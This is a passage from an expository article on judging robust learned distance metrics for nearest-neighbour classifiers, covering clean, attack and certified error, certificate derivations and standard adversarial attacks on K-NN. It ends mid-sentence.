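# Clean error, certified error and attack error in judging robust distance metrics

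## Learned distances and the three errors used to judge them

Metric learning is a branch of machine learning that fits a distance function to data, so that similar items end up close together and dissimilar items far apart. Face-recognition systems use such a function to compare a new photograph with stored ones, and document searches use one to rank texts by their similarity to a query. General-purpose distances such as the Euclidean one often miss what matters in a particular dataset, and tuning a distance by hand is slow. Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013), in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*, give these as the reasons for learning a distance from examples.

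A learned distance can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still be fragile. A small, deliberate change to a photograph may change which stored photograph is nearest, and therefore which name the system returns. A metric is robust if its nearest-neighbour decisions stay the same under such changes up to a stated size. Researchers judge such metrics by three error rates. Clean error is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Attack error is the share it gets wrong under a particular attack, including those it already got wrong. Certified error is the share not proven to be classified correctly under every change up to the stated size. In *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) report all three for six distance metrics on six datasets.

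### How a learned distance classifies

Most methods learn from pairs or triplets of training items. A pair constraint specifies whether two items should be similar, and a triplet constraint specifies that one item should be more similar to a second than to a third. The algorithm searches for the distance function that violates these constraints least. Large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), which Bellet and colleagues count among the most widely used methods, starts by finding each training item's closest neighbours of the same class under the Euclidean distance. It then searches for a metric that keeps those neighbours close and items of other classes further away by a margin, with no term in the objective for altered inputs.

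The learned distance is usually used in a K-nearest-neighbour (K-NN) classifier, which keeps a gallery of labelled examples. Given a new input, called the query, the classifier computes the query's distance to every example in the gallery, takes the K closest and returns their most common label. With K = 1, it returns the label of the nearest example.

A common form for the learned distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which in its squared version is

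d(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′).

The matrix M is what the algorithm learns. It has to be positive semi-definite, meaning that no squared distance comes out negative. Any such matrix factors as M = GᵀG, and the formula then reduces to the squared length of Gx − Gx′. So a Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance after a linear map G has stretched, shrunk or rotated the data. If M is the identity matrix, nothing moves and the Euclidean distance returns. If M has low rank, G drops some directions altogether, and two inputs that differ only in those directions have distance zero. (Many texts put a square root over the formula. It makes no difference to which neighbour is nearest.)

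The choice of M can change which stored example is nearest to a query. For a query at (0, 0) and stored examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), the squared Euclidean distances are 1 and 2.25, so the first example is nearer. If M is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the squared distances become 4 and 2.25, and the second example is nearer. If the two examples have different labels, a 1-NN classifier's prediction changes even though the data are the same.

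The metric stretches an attacker's changes in the same way. Under this M, shifting the query by 0.5 along the first axis moves it as far, in the learned distance, as shifting it by 1.0 along the second. But the limit on the attacker applies in the original input space, where the first shift is half the size of the second. A metric that gives much more weight to a few directions may separate the classes well but also make those directions easy to exploit. The absolute size of the learned distances doesn't matter here, because multiplying M by 100 makes every squared distance a hundred times larger without changing the order of the neighbours.

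### Perturbations, threat models and ε*

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to make the classifier fail, and the altered input is an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies the use of such examples against a deployed system as an "evasion attack". Testing with random noise is a poor substitute for a deliberate search. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an adversary searches for it deliberately.

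Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Without one, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For nearest-neighbour metrics the usual choices are these:

- The attacker wants any wrong label, rather than one label in particular.
- The attacker may change the query but cannot touch the gallery or the matrix M.
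- The change δ must stay within a radius r, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length; the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature.
- The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the system) to black-box (little more than the answers to queries).

Wang and colleagues use the ℓ2 norm. They attack K-NN with K = 11 using a black-box method that has access only to the predicted labels. An attack result depends on what the attacker knows, since a better-informed attacker may succeed where this one failed. A certificate holds regardless of the attacker's knowledge because it is a proof about every perturbation below a stated size.

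For each test input x with true label y there is some smallest change that makes the classifier f fail. Its size is the minimal adversarial perturbation:

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y.

If the classifier gets x wrong, no change is necessary, so ε*(x) = 0. Papers differ on this convention. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, first define a "robustness radius", the distance from x to the nearest point with a different predicted label, whether or not the prediction at x is right. On that measure, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust. They therefore add "astuteness", the share of inputs on which the classifier is correct and has a robustness radius of at least r. Setting ε* to zero for misclassified inputs includes the same correctness requirement without a second quantity.

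ε* is hard to compute. For K-NN, an exact search runs through the possible sets of K neighbours that would produce a wrong vote, and the number of sets grows exponentially with K. Wang, Liu and colleagues can compute ε* exactly for K = 1, but for K = 11 they have to settle for lower and upper bounds.

An attack supplies the upper one. If it finds a perturbation that works, the size of that perturbation, a(x), cannot be smaller than ε*(x), because ε*(x) is the smallest that works. A certificate supplies the lower one: a proof that nothing smaller than c(x) works puts ε*(x) at c(x) or above. Hence, for every input,

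c(x) ≤ ε*(x) ≤ a(x).

If the attack finds nothing at all, a(x) is infinite and the inequality still holds.

### The errors and their order

Each error at radius r is now a matter of counting test inputs and dividing by how many there are.

| Error | Test inputs that count |
|---|---|
| Clean error | f(x) ≠ y |
| Attack error at r | a(x) ≤ r |
| Robust error at r | ε*(x) ≤ r |
| Certified error at r | c(x) ≤ r |

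Robust error is the most desirable measure, but it can rarely be computed. As a function of the radius r, it is the cumulative distribution of ε* over the test inputs, so it never decreases as r grows.

The order of the four follows from the inequality. Take an input that the attack breaks within the radius, so a(x) ≤ r. Since ε*(x) is no larger than a(x), the input also counts towards robust error. Since c(x) is no larger than ε*(x), it counts towards certified error too. An input that the classifier gets wrong without any help has a(x) = 0 and counts at every radius. Each group of inputs therefore sits inside the next, and

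clean error ≤ attack error ≤ robust error ≤ certified error.

According to *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), a successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, a failed attack leaves open whether another would succeed, and a deterministic certificate implies robustness. A missing certificate does not show that the input is vulnerable, because the proof technique may be too weak to reach the radius, even when the radius is zero. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Wang, Liu and colleagues report a clean error of 0.031 for the Euclidean distance with K = 11 and a certified error of 0.038 at radius zero. For about seven inputs in a thousand, the classifier is right but the bound is too loose to certify any positive radius.

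Many papers report accuracies instead of errors, which reverses the inequalities. Certified accuracy lies below true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack lies above it. Terms also vary between papers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that a verifier proves robust, while Wang, Liu and colleagues use "empirical robust error" for the result of an attack. They also call this result the "attack success rate", a term that elsewhere often excludes inputs misclassified before the attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that attack success rate equals one minus robust accuracy for a model with 100% test accuracy, but few models reach that.

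The ordering requires the errors to refer to the same classifier, test inputs, norm and radius. The classifier is the same only if K and the gallery match as well as M, so an attack error at K = 1 and a certified error at K = 11 do not bound the same robust error. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri show how much K can matter. If K stays fixed while the gallery grows without limit, the robustness radius shrinks to zero wherever both labels remain possible, under mild continuity assumptions. If K grows fast enough with the gallery, the robustness of K-NN approaches that of the best possible classifier.

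Two of the conditions fail together in a recent study. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, tests a classifier of network traffic rather than a learned metric, but the errors are compared in the same way. On one dataset, 91.4% of inputs withstand the attack at a budget of 0.05, and certified accuracy at radius 0.05 is 67.5%. These figures are not directly comparable, although their order is the expected one. The attack figure covers only inputs that the classifier got right beforehand, while the certified figure covers all inputs. The attack budget is also measured in ℓ∞ and the certificate in ℓ2. An attacker who shifts each of the 14 controllable features by 0.05 produces a change of ℓ2 length 0.05 × √14, or about 0.187, which is far outside the certified radius. At radius 0.187, certified accuracy drops to 55.0%. Li calls the observed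 order "partially structural" and says that it does not validate the certificate.

When the conditions do hold, the inequality can be used to detect mistakes. If a(x) is smaller than c(x) for even one input, there is a mistake in the proof, the code or the measurement of the perturbation. Checking each input is better than comparing averages, where a few violations can go unnoticed.

### Five inputs at radius 1.0

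Suppose a test set has five inputs, and the three sizes are known for each. The last four columns show whether each input counts as an error at radius 1.0.

| Input | c(x) | ε*(x) | a(x) | Clean | Attack | Robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no | no | no | yes |
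| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | no | no | no | no |
| Error | | | | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Input 3 is vulnerable because a change of size 0.9 is enough, but the attack found only a larger one, of size 1.3. Input 4 is safe at this radius but still counts as a certified error, because the proof only covers changes up to 0.9. In practice, the evaluator can't see the ε* column. For these two inputs, the evaluator has only a pair of bounds on either side of 1.0, and can't tell from them that one input is vulnerable and the other safe. The gap, certified error minus attack error, is 0.4 here because two of the five inputs are undecided. From these bounds, robust error could be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

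The gap between attack error and certified error can have different causes at different radii. At radius 0.5, attack error is 0.2, while robust and certified error are both 0.4. The proof can't be improved at this radius, and the gap of 0.2 comes from a weak attack that misses input 2. At radius 1.5, the gap is also 0.2, but it comes from a loose bound. Attack and robust error are both 0.8, and certified error is 1.0 because input 5 has a bound of exactly 1.5 and the definition counts ties as errors.

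The example also shows how the choice of denominator changes the reported rate. Four of the five inputs start out correct, and the attack breaks one of them at radius 1.0. The success rate over correct inputs would therefore be 25%, while the attack error over all five inputs is 40% because it also counts the input that was already wrong.

A second metric, tested on the same inputs at radius 1.0, has a clean error of 0.2, an attack error of 0.2 and a certified error of 1.0. Its attack error is lower than the first metric's, but its certified error is higher, and its robust error may lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0. When do these errors justify calling one metric more robust than the other?

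## How certified error is computed for a nearest-neighbour classifier

To compare two metrics by certified error, an evaluator needs a number c(x) for every test input x. No change to x smaller than c(x) can make the prediction wrong. For a K-NN classifier with a Mahalanobis distance, the evaluator can find c(x) with fairly elementary geometry, by doing a calculation for each pair of gallery points in which one has x's true label and the other doesn't, and then combining the results.

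### One neighbour from each class

Call the query x, the gallery point with the right label x⁺ and the point with a wrong label x⁻. If these two points are the whole gallery, a 1-NN classifier gets x right as long as x⁺ is nearer. An attacker who shifts the query by δ succeeds once

d(x + δ, x⁻) ≤ d(x + δ, x⁺).

(A tie counts as a success for the attacker, which keeps the proof on the safe side.) Both sides, written out, contain the same term δᵀMδ, and it cancels. What remains is linear in δ:

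2 δᵀM(x⁺ − x⁻) ≤ −[d(x, x⁻) − d(x, x⁺)].

The shifted queries that satisfy this condition fill one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. ("Plane" will do for any number of dimensions.) The shortest way to a plane is the perpendicular, which here runs along M(x⁺ − x⁻), and its length is

[d(x, x⁻) − d(x, x⁺)]₊ / (2‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖).

The subscript + replaces a negative value with zero, because a query already on the wrong side needs no change. Wang and colleagues derive this closed form in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, and the rest of their method depends on it.

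If M is the identity matrix, the plane is the perpendicular bisector of the two gallery points. Under any other M it still passes through their midpoint, because the midpoint is equally far from both in every Mahalanobis distance, but it may tilt. The tilt can bring the plane much closer to the query. Take x = (0, 0), x⁺ = (1, 0) and x⁻ = (0, 3):

| | M = I | M = diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| d(x, x⁻) | 9 | 9 |
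| d(x, x⁺) | 1 | 4 |
| Difference | 8 | 5 |
| M(x⁺ − x⁻) | (1, −3) | (4, −3) |
| Length of that vector | 3.162 | 5 |
| Distance to the plane | 1.265 | 0.5 |
| Shortest successful change | (−0.4, 1.2) | (−0.4, 0.3) |

Both metrics classify x correctly, so their clean error on this input is the same. A change of 0.5 is enough to flip the label under diag(4, 1), while the Euclidean distance requires a change of 1.265. At radius 1.0, x therefore counts as a certified error for diag(4, 1) but not for the Euclidean distance.

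Multiplying M by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula by 100, so the result, a length in the input space, does not change. The difference between the two squared distances, however, grows in proportion to M. Doubling the second metric to diag(8, 2) raises the difference to 10, more than the 8 under the Euclidean distance, while the distance to the plane is still 0.5. So the margin that LMNN enforces between squared distances in the learned metric is not a certificate, however large it is.

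### The bound for a single nearest neighbour

A real gallery has many points with the right label and many with a wrong one. For a wrong-label point x_j to become the nearest neighbour, the query has to get past the plane between x_j and each right-label point, so it must move at least the distance to the farthest plane it has to cross. The attacker can choose any x_j, so the smallest of these distances over all wrong-label points is a lower bound on ε*(x).

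Suppose the right-label points are now (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −2), and the wrong-label points are (0, 3), (0, 4) and (4, 0). The query is still at the origin and the distance is Euclidean. The distances to the nine planes are:

| Right-label point | Plane with (0, 3) | Plane with (0, 4) | Plane with (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.265 | 1.819 | 2.500 |
| (−1, 0) | 1.265 | 1.819 | 1.500 |
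| (0, −2) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.342 |
| Largest in column | 1.265 | 1.819 | 2.500 |

The smallest column maximum is 1.265, so c(x) = 1.265. This is a valid bound, but ε*(x) is a little larger. The closest point on the plane between (1, 0) and (0, 3) is (−0.4, 1.2), as before, but a query there is nearer to (−1, 0) than to either of them, so its label hasn't changed. The shortest move that reaches both planes is straight up to (0, 1.333), so ε*(x) = 1.333.

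The bound is also only modestly below the exact value on real data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, the Euclidean forerunner of the 2020 study, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) computed both values for 100 correctly classified test images. On MNIST, the bound averaged 1.370 and the exact value 1.491. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images in the same format, the averages were 1.073 and 1.128.

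### Why 1-NN has an exact answer

Those exact values are available because the problem for each x_j is to find the shortest δ that satisfies one linear condition for each right-label point. This is a convex quadratic programme, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. The evaluator solves one programme for each wrong-label point and keeps the smallest answer, which is ε*(x).

The gallery points divide the space into regions, each made up of the locations closest to one gallery point (a Voronoi diagram). ε*(x) is the distance from the query to the closest region with a wrong label. Computing the whole diagram takes time exponential in the number of features, so it is infeasible for images. The quadratic programmes avoid this by finding the distance to one region at a time.

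Solving every programme takes polynomial time but can still be slow. MNIST has about 54,000 training images with a label other than the query's, and a commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve a single programme with 6,000 variables. At that rate, one test image would take more than twelve days. Wang and colleagues avoid nearly all of this work by screening. They sort the wrong-label points by distance from the query and solve the programme for the nearest one, which gives a perturbation that is certain to change the classifier's prediction. Before each later programme, they compute the plane distances for a few right-label points. If any of these distances exceeds the size of the smallest perturbation found so far, that programme can't give the minimum, so they skip it.

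In the six-point example, solving the programme for (0, 3) gives 1.333. The column maxima for (0, 4) and (4, 0) are 1.819 and 2.500, both above 1.333, so the evaluator can drop these points without solving their programmes. On MNIST, screening left an average of 2.53 programmes per test image, compared with 25.49 without the sorting. The authors also wrote a solver that uses the fact that the best perturbation touches only a few planes, on average about 50 out of roughly 7,600. With these improvements, the exact method took 178 seconds for 100 MNIST images.

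The programmes also link attacks to certificates. Each has a dual, a companion problem in which every admissible solution gives a value no higher than the programme's minimum. An attacker who solves some of the original programmes obtains a successful perturbation, and so an upper bound on ε*(x). A verifier who finds an admissible dual solution for every wrong-label point obtains a lower bound, and the plane distances are the simplest such solutions. The two bounds are equal when all the programmes and their duals are solved to optimality.

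With K = 1, c(x), ε*(x) and a(x) can all be equal, in which case certified, robust and attack error are the same at every radius. The 2019 experiments illustrate this on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, for which the quadratic programmes become linear. Attack error and certified error were both 27.06% for 1-NN, compared with 81.68% and 100% respectively for a small convolutional network.

In the 2020 study, Wang and colleagues extend the exact method to Mahalanobis distances. The conditions on δ are still linear, so little changes except the formula for the planes. Their 1-NN results are therefore exact robust errors for the test inputs they used, and the value at radius zero is the clean error.

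### The bound for a vote among K neighbours

With more than one neighbour, the classifier predicts by majority vote. Let K be odd and let k = (K + 1)/2 be the smallest majority, so k = 6 when K = 11. With two classes, the prediction is wrong if at least k of the K nearest neighbours have the wrong label. The attacker therefore needs k wrong-label points to be closer to the input than all but at most k − 1 of the right-label points. Those k − 1 points can be among the K neighbours because they would be outvoted.

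For one MNIST image with K = 11, an exact search would face about 10⁴² ways of choosing the k wrong-label points and the k − 1 points to leave out, each with its own quadratic programme. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, where they explain a decision by finding the smallest change of features that would have altered it. For the ℓ2 distance, they give an algorithm that runs in n^O(K) time for n gallery points, which is polynomial for any fixed K. They also prove that the problem is NP-complete when K is part of the input and W[1]-hard with K as the parameter, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can remove K from the exponent of n.

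Wang and colleagues fall back on the plane distances. Write s(i, j) for the distance from the query to the plane between right-label point i and wrong-label point j, with a minus sign if the query is already on the wrong side. Their theorem is

ε*(x) ≥ the k-th smallest, over wrong-label points j, of [the k-th largest, over right-label points i, of s(i, j)].

The inner part accounts for the attacker being able to leave out, for a given x_j, the k − 1 right-label points with the farthest planes. The farthest plane left to cross is then the k-th farthest. The outer part accounts for the attacker needing k wrong-label points. Even if the attacker picks the k easiest, the hardest of them has the k-th smallest value. If the result is negative, the evaluator sets c(x) to zero.

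For K = 3 in the six-point example, k is 2. The second-largest entries in the three columns are 1.265, 1.819 and 1.500, and the second-smallest of these is 1.500. So the certificate covers every change smaller than 1.5, compared with 1.265 for K = 1.

The calculation compares every right-label point with every wrong-label point, so its running time grows as O(N²) for a gallery of N points, whatever K is. One MNIST image requires about 324 million comparisons. Using only a subset of the right-label points saves time and still gives a valid bound, because removing rows from the table can only lower the k-th largest entry. Wang and colleagues don't do this when they report certified errors, since it would make the bound looser. But removing wrong-label points can raise the result above ε*(x), in which case the proof fails.

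### Where the bound loses ground

Each simplification in the proof can only lower the result, which keeps the bound valid and also makes it pessimistic.

Most of the loss in the six-point example has the same cause as before, because the bound uses only the distance to the farthest relevant plane, while the query has to cross several planes together. For K = 3, the critical plane lies between (−1, 0) and (4, 0), at a distance of 1.5. But a query at (1.5, 0) is still nearer to (−1, 0) than to (0, 3), so only one of its three nearest neighbours has the wrong label. It has to move up by another 0.833 to bring in a second. That makes ε*(x) about 1.716, so the bound is 13% too low, compared with 5% for K = 1.

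The vote adds a loss of its own. In a real attack, the k − 1 right-label points left out of account are the same for all the wrong-label points that have to get past the rest. The bound allows a separate choice for each column of the table, which is more freedom than any attacker has. (It makes no difference in the six-point example, where leaving out (1, 0) suits every column.)

When there are more than two classes, the proof treats all wrong labels as a single class. On MNIST with K = 11, for example, a handwritten 4 might have five neighbours labelled 4, three labelled 9, two labelled 7 and one labelled 1. The classifier returns 4 because it is the most common label, but the bound gives no certificate for this image because six of the 11 neighbours have wrong labels.

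This last simplification explains why certified error can exceed clean error at radius zero. When the query doesn't move, only its side of each plane matters, and the bound is positive exactly when more than half of the K nearest neighbours have the right label. With two classes, this is the same as the condition for a correct prediction, apart from ties in distance, but with ten classes it is stricter. This would explain the gap of seven inputs in a thousand that Wang and colleagues report for the Euclidean distance on MNIST with K = 11. For those inputs, the right digit very probably won the vote with five or fewer of the 11 neighbours.

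Their results for Splice, a two-class dataset, offer a check on this explanation. The two errors at radius zero are identical for all five learned metrics, but for the Euclidean distance the certified error is 0.333 and the clean error is 0.306. Ties probably cause this difference. Splice encodes DNA sequences as 60 categorical features, so many gallery points are at exactly the same Euclidean distance from a query, and the bound resolves every tie against the classifier.

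At larger radii the looseness is harder to measure, because nobody has the exact value to compare with. The 2019 paper gives an idea of its growth. On a two-class version of MNIST (zeros and eights), Wang and colleagues set the average bound beside the average size of the perturbations that their own attack found, for 100 correctly classified images:

| K | Lower bound | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 |
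| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 |

The authors call these bounds tight, which is fair for K = 1, but at K = 9 the upper bound is 73% above the lower bound. As K grows, the certified size falls slightly while the attack needs larger and larger changes. Either a vote among more neighbours is much harder to overturn than the lower bound shows, or the attack gets worse at finding small changes, or both. The table doesn't show how much each contributes to the gap.

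In the 2020 study, the robust error of 1-NN with the Euclidean distance on MNIST at radius 1.0 is exactly 0.274. For K = 11, the certified error is 0.360 and the attack error is 0.104, so the robust error could be anywhere between them.

### Other routes to a certificate

The plane formula uses the positions of the individual gallery points. A cruder but more general method uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much a function can enlarge the distance between two inputs. For a fixed matrix M, moving the query by δ changes its distance to any gallery point (with the square root taken) by at most √λ ‖δ‖, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M. In the worst case, the distance to the right-label point grows by that amount and the distance to the wrong-label point shrinks by the same amount. The 1-NN label therefore cannot change as long as 2√λ ‖δ‖ is smaller than the difference between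 the two original distances.

In the two-point example, this gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1.0 for the Euclidean distance, compared with 1.265 from the plane formula. For diag(4, 1) it gives (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25, half the true value, because the Lipschitz constant is set by the most heavily weighted axis, whatever the direction of the change. Two evaluators who certified the same metric by these two methods could report quite different errors.

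The Lipschitz method also works where there are no planes. In *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, Touza (2026) proves such a guarantee for a metric whose matrix varies with the position of the query. Changing the query also changes the matrix, so the Lipschitz constant must include an extra term. With the settings in Touza's experiments, that term alone is about 4,800 × ϱ²/τ, where ϱ is the radius of a ball containing all the data and τ is a typical squared distance from a data point to the nearest of a few reference points. If ϱ² is at least as large as τ, as one would expect, the certificate covers a change of no more than about 1/9,600 of the difference between the two distances. The theorem is correct, but a certified error computed from it would be close to 1 at any radius of practical interest. Touza doesn't compute one, and instead tests robustness by adding Gaussian noise to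 the test points.

The units of the radius also matter. *COMPLEX* (2026) certifies 1-NN labels for persistence modules, which are algebraic summaries of a dataset's shape, and its radius is a distance between modules. To compare this radius with an attack on the original data, an evaluator would first have to prove how far a change of a given size in the data can move the module.

For K-NN with a single Mahalanobis matrix and a radius in the input space, none of this recent work replaces the 2020 bound. The complexity results of Barceló and colleagues suggest that an exact method may be practical for K = 3 on a small gallery, but that any usable certificate for K = 11 on a large one will have to be an approximation. If the classifier and the attacker's budget both use the ℓ1 distance, the boundary between two points is no longer flat, and they show that even deciding whether a successful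 change of a given size exists is NP-complete.

### Training a metric on the bound

The plane formula is an explicit function of M, so it has a gradient, and an algorithm can adjust M to push the planes away from the training points. Wang and colleagues base adversarially robust metric learning (ARML) on this idea. Their starting objective is the average over training points of a loss ℓ(ε*), where ℓ never increases as ε* grows. Each training point is classified using only the others. Otherwise it would be its own nearest neighbour, and every metric would look perfect for K = 1.

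Because ε* is too hard to compute for larger K, ARML uses the K-NN bound instead. Recomputing that bound for every training point at every step is still too slow, so ARML approximates further. For each training point, it randomly picks one of the 10 nearest points with the same label and one of the 10 nearest with a different label, measuring distance with the current M. It computes s for this single pair and takes a gradient step. The matrix M starts as the identity and keeps the form GᵀG throughout. In the experiments the loss is −s, so ARML maximises the average distance to the planes of randomly chosen nearby pairs.

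In the two-point example with M = diag(a, 1), the distance from the query to the plane is (9 − a)/(2√(a² + 9)). It rises from 0.5 at a = 4 to 1.265 at a = 1 and 1.5 at a = 0, so a gradient step would lower the weight on the first axis. Multiplying all of M by a positive constant would not change the distance. The signed value s is also convenient for training because it still gives a gradient when the wrong-label point is nearer and s is negative, whereas the version with the subscript + is flat at zero there.

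Because of its approximations, ARML does not optimise certified error directly. The final objective contains neither K nor a radius, so one trained matrix serves for every K and every radius in the tables. An average can also rise without the error rate improving. Moving one training point's plane from a distance of 3 to 4 raises the average as much as moving another's from 0.5 to 1.5, although only the second move helps at radius 1.0. And the value of s for a random pair is not a lower bound on ε*, because another wrong-label point may have a closer plane. Training therefore provides no certificates, and Wang and colleagues compute them afterwards, using the full bound on test inputs for all the metrics they compare. ARML's certified errors are lower than those of the other metrics on most datasets and at most radii, so training with this crude objective evidently does improve M.

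### Certified neighbourhoods of training points

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020) derive the same plane formula from a different starting point in *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning*. They define the certified neighbourhood of a training point as the largest sphere within which the point can move without changing its nearest neighbour's label. For one same-label and one different-label neighbour, the sphere's radius is the point's distance to the plane. They call this distance the adversarial margin.

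The margin can be turned into a penalty that can be added to existing methods. If the same-label neighbour is nearer, the penalty is [τ² − margin²]₊, which falls to zero once the margin reaches a chosen target τ. If the different-label neighbour is nearer, the penalty is τ². Training therefore concentrates on points close to a boundary, whereas ARML's loss rewards a larger distance for every point without limit. Adding the penalty to LMNN gives LMNN-CR, which takes its pairs from 3 same-label neighbours and the 10 nearest different-label points, selected by Euclidean distance.

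Although the title includes the word "certified", the results can't be compared with certified error. The spheres are centred on training points and guarantee nothing about test inputs that lie elsewhere. Computing a certified error would require applying the K-NN bound to each test input, using the matrix that LMNN-CR produces. Yang and colleagues instead report the accuracy of a 3-NN classifier on clean test data and on test data with Gaussian noise. LMNN-CR beats LMNN on 9 of 10 small datasets without noise, and on all 10 with fairly strong noise.

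On a 4,000-image subset of MNIST, the average margin grows from 0.153 with LMNN to 0.223 with LMNN-CR. Under spherical noise with an average length of 0.294, accuracy is 88.4% for LMNN and 90.8% for LMNN-CR. Most predictions stay correct even though the noise is longer than the average margin, because it is spread evenly over 784 pixels and its typical component in any one direction is only about 0.01. An attacker can direct the whole 0.294 toward the nearest plane.

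## How attack error is measured and why it can be too low

An attacker must find the nearest boundary before directing a whole perturbation toward it, so attack error depends on how well the attacker searches. A successful attack can be confirmed by adding the perturbation to the input and running the classifier. A failed attack doesn't prove that the input is safe, because the attacker may have missed a perturbation that works, but the evaluator still counts the input as correctly classified. A weak search therefore lowers the attack error and makes the metric look more robust than it is.

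Suppose, for example, that every perturbation an attack finds is 25% longer than the shortest one that works. An input then counts as broken at radius 1.0 only if ε*(x) is 0.8 or less, so the attack error reported for radius 1.0 is the robust error at radius 0.8. Real attacks on K-NN classifiers have overshot the shortest perturbation by averages ranging from 0% to more than 200%.

### Why K-NN is awkward to attack

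Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient. They compute how a slight change in each pixel would affect the score for the right label, take a small step that lowers the score, and repeat. This doesn't work on K-NN because its output is a step function. As the query moves, the label changes only when enough of the K nearest neighbours have changed to overturn the vote. The gradient is therefore zero except at the points where the label changes, where it doesn't exist.

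An attacker who knows the gallery can work with regions instead. For any set of K gallery points, the places where those points are the K nearest form a polyhedron, and the label is constant inside it. For a gallery of n points, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, count up to "n choose K" such regions, each with up to K(n − K) flat sides. With 2,000 gallery images, that makes:

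| K | Regions, at most | Sides per region, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,999 |
| 3 | 1.3 billion | 5,991 |
| 5 | 265 trillion | 9,975 |

Checking every region with a different label is feasible for K = 1. For larger K, practical attacks search only a small part of the space, and they differ mainly in how they choose that part.

### Straight lines and random walks

The simplest attacks move the query in a straight line until the label changes. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) describes two. The first moves the query toward the average of all training images in the closest other class. The second moves it toward a nearby training example with a wrong label or, if K is larger than 1, toward the centre of a small cluster of such examples. Both take little computation and need only the gallery and the predicted labels.

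For K = 1, Sitawarin and Wagner claim that searching along the straight line from the query to each wrong-label example finds the smallest perturbation. Wang and colleagues showed in 2019 that this is false and that the perturbation found can exceed the smallest one by an arbitrarily large factor. With the query at (0, 0), a right-label point at (0, 4) and a wrong-label point at (1, 4), the boundary is the vertical line halfway between the two points, so moving the query 0.5 to the right is enough. The straight line toward (1, 4) meets the boundary at (0.5, 2), a distance of 2.06 from the query. If both gallery points move up to height 40, the smallest perturbation ε* is still 0.5, but the straight-line attack needs one of about 20.

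The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), avoids this problem by following the boundary. It starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong, such as an image of something else. At each step, the attacker makes a small random move sideways and then a small move toward the original, keeping the new position only if the label there is still wrong. The attacker needs only the predicted label, so the method works for any metric and any K. It often takes many thousands of queries per image, because most random moves in a space of 784 pixels make very little progress.

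A walk like this can also get stuck. In the six-point example with K = 1, the right-label points were (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −2), the wrong-label points were (0, 3), (0, 4) and (4, 0), and ε* was 1.333. A walk that starts at (4, 0) soon reaches (2.5, 0), on the boundary with (1, 0), and stops there because every nearby wrong-label position is farther from the query. To reach the best position, at (0, 1.333), it would first have to move out to a distance of 3.3. The attack therefore reports 2.5, and at radius 2.0 the evaluator counts a vulnerable input as correct. A second walk from (0, 3) would have found the right answer almost immediately, so evaluators should start from several different examples.

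### Smooth substitutes

Another way around the missing gradient is to attack a smooth approximation of the classifier and then try the result on the real one. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) does this for 1-NN. To predict the label of x, its approximation averages the gallery points' labels, weighting each point z in proportion to exp(−‖z − x‖²), so the nearest point usually dominates but the output changes smoothly.

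The attack works only if the imitation has a useful gradient and a boundary close to the real one, and neither is guaranteed. Suppose a gallery has one right-label point and one wrong-label point, 10 apart, and their squared distances from the query differ by 40. The real boundary is 2.0 from the query. But the wrong-label point gets about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the vote, which is lost to rounding when a computer adds it to 1. A program that computes its loss from the right label's share would then get a gradient of zero and might report that the attack had failed.

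Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack uses only a few training examples, which they call guide samples. A K-NN vote counts an example if it is closer than the K-th nearest neighbour, at distance η, and they replace this hard cut-off with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. They choose the guide samples once, at the start, and also keep η fixed. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, found that both choices go out of date as the query moves. Their revised attack looks for the δ that minimises

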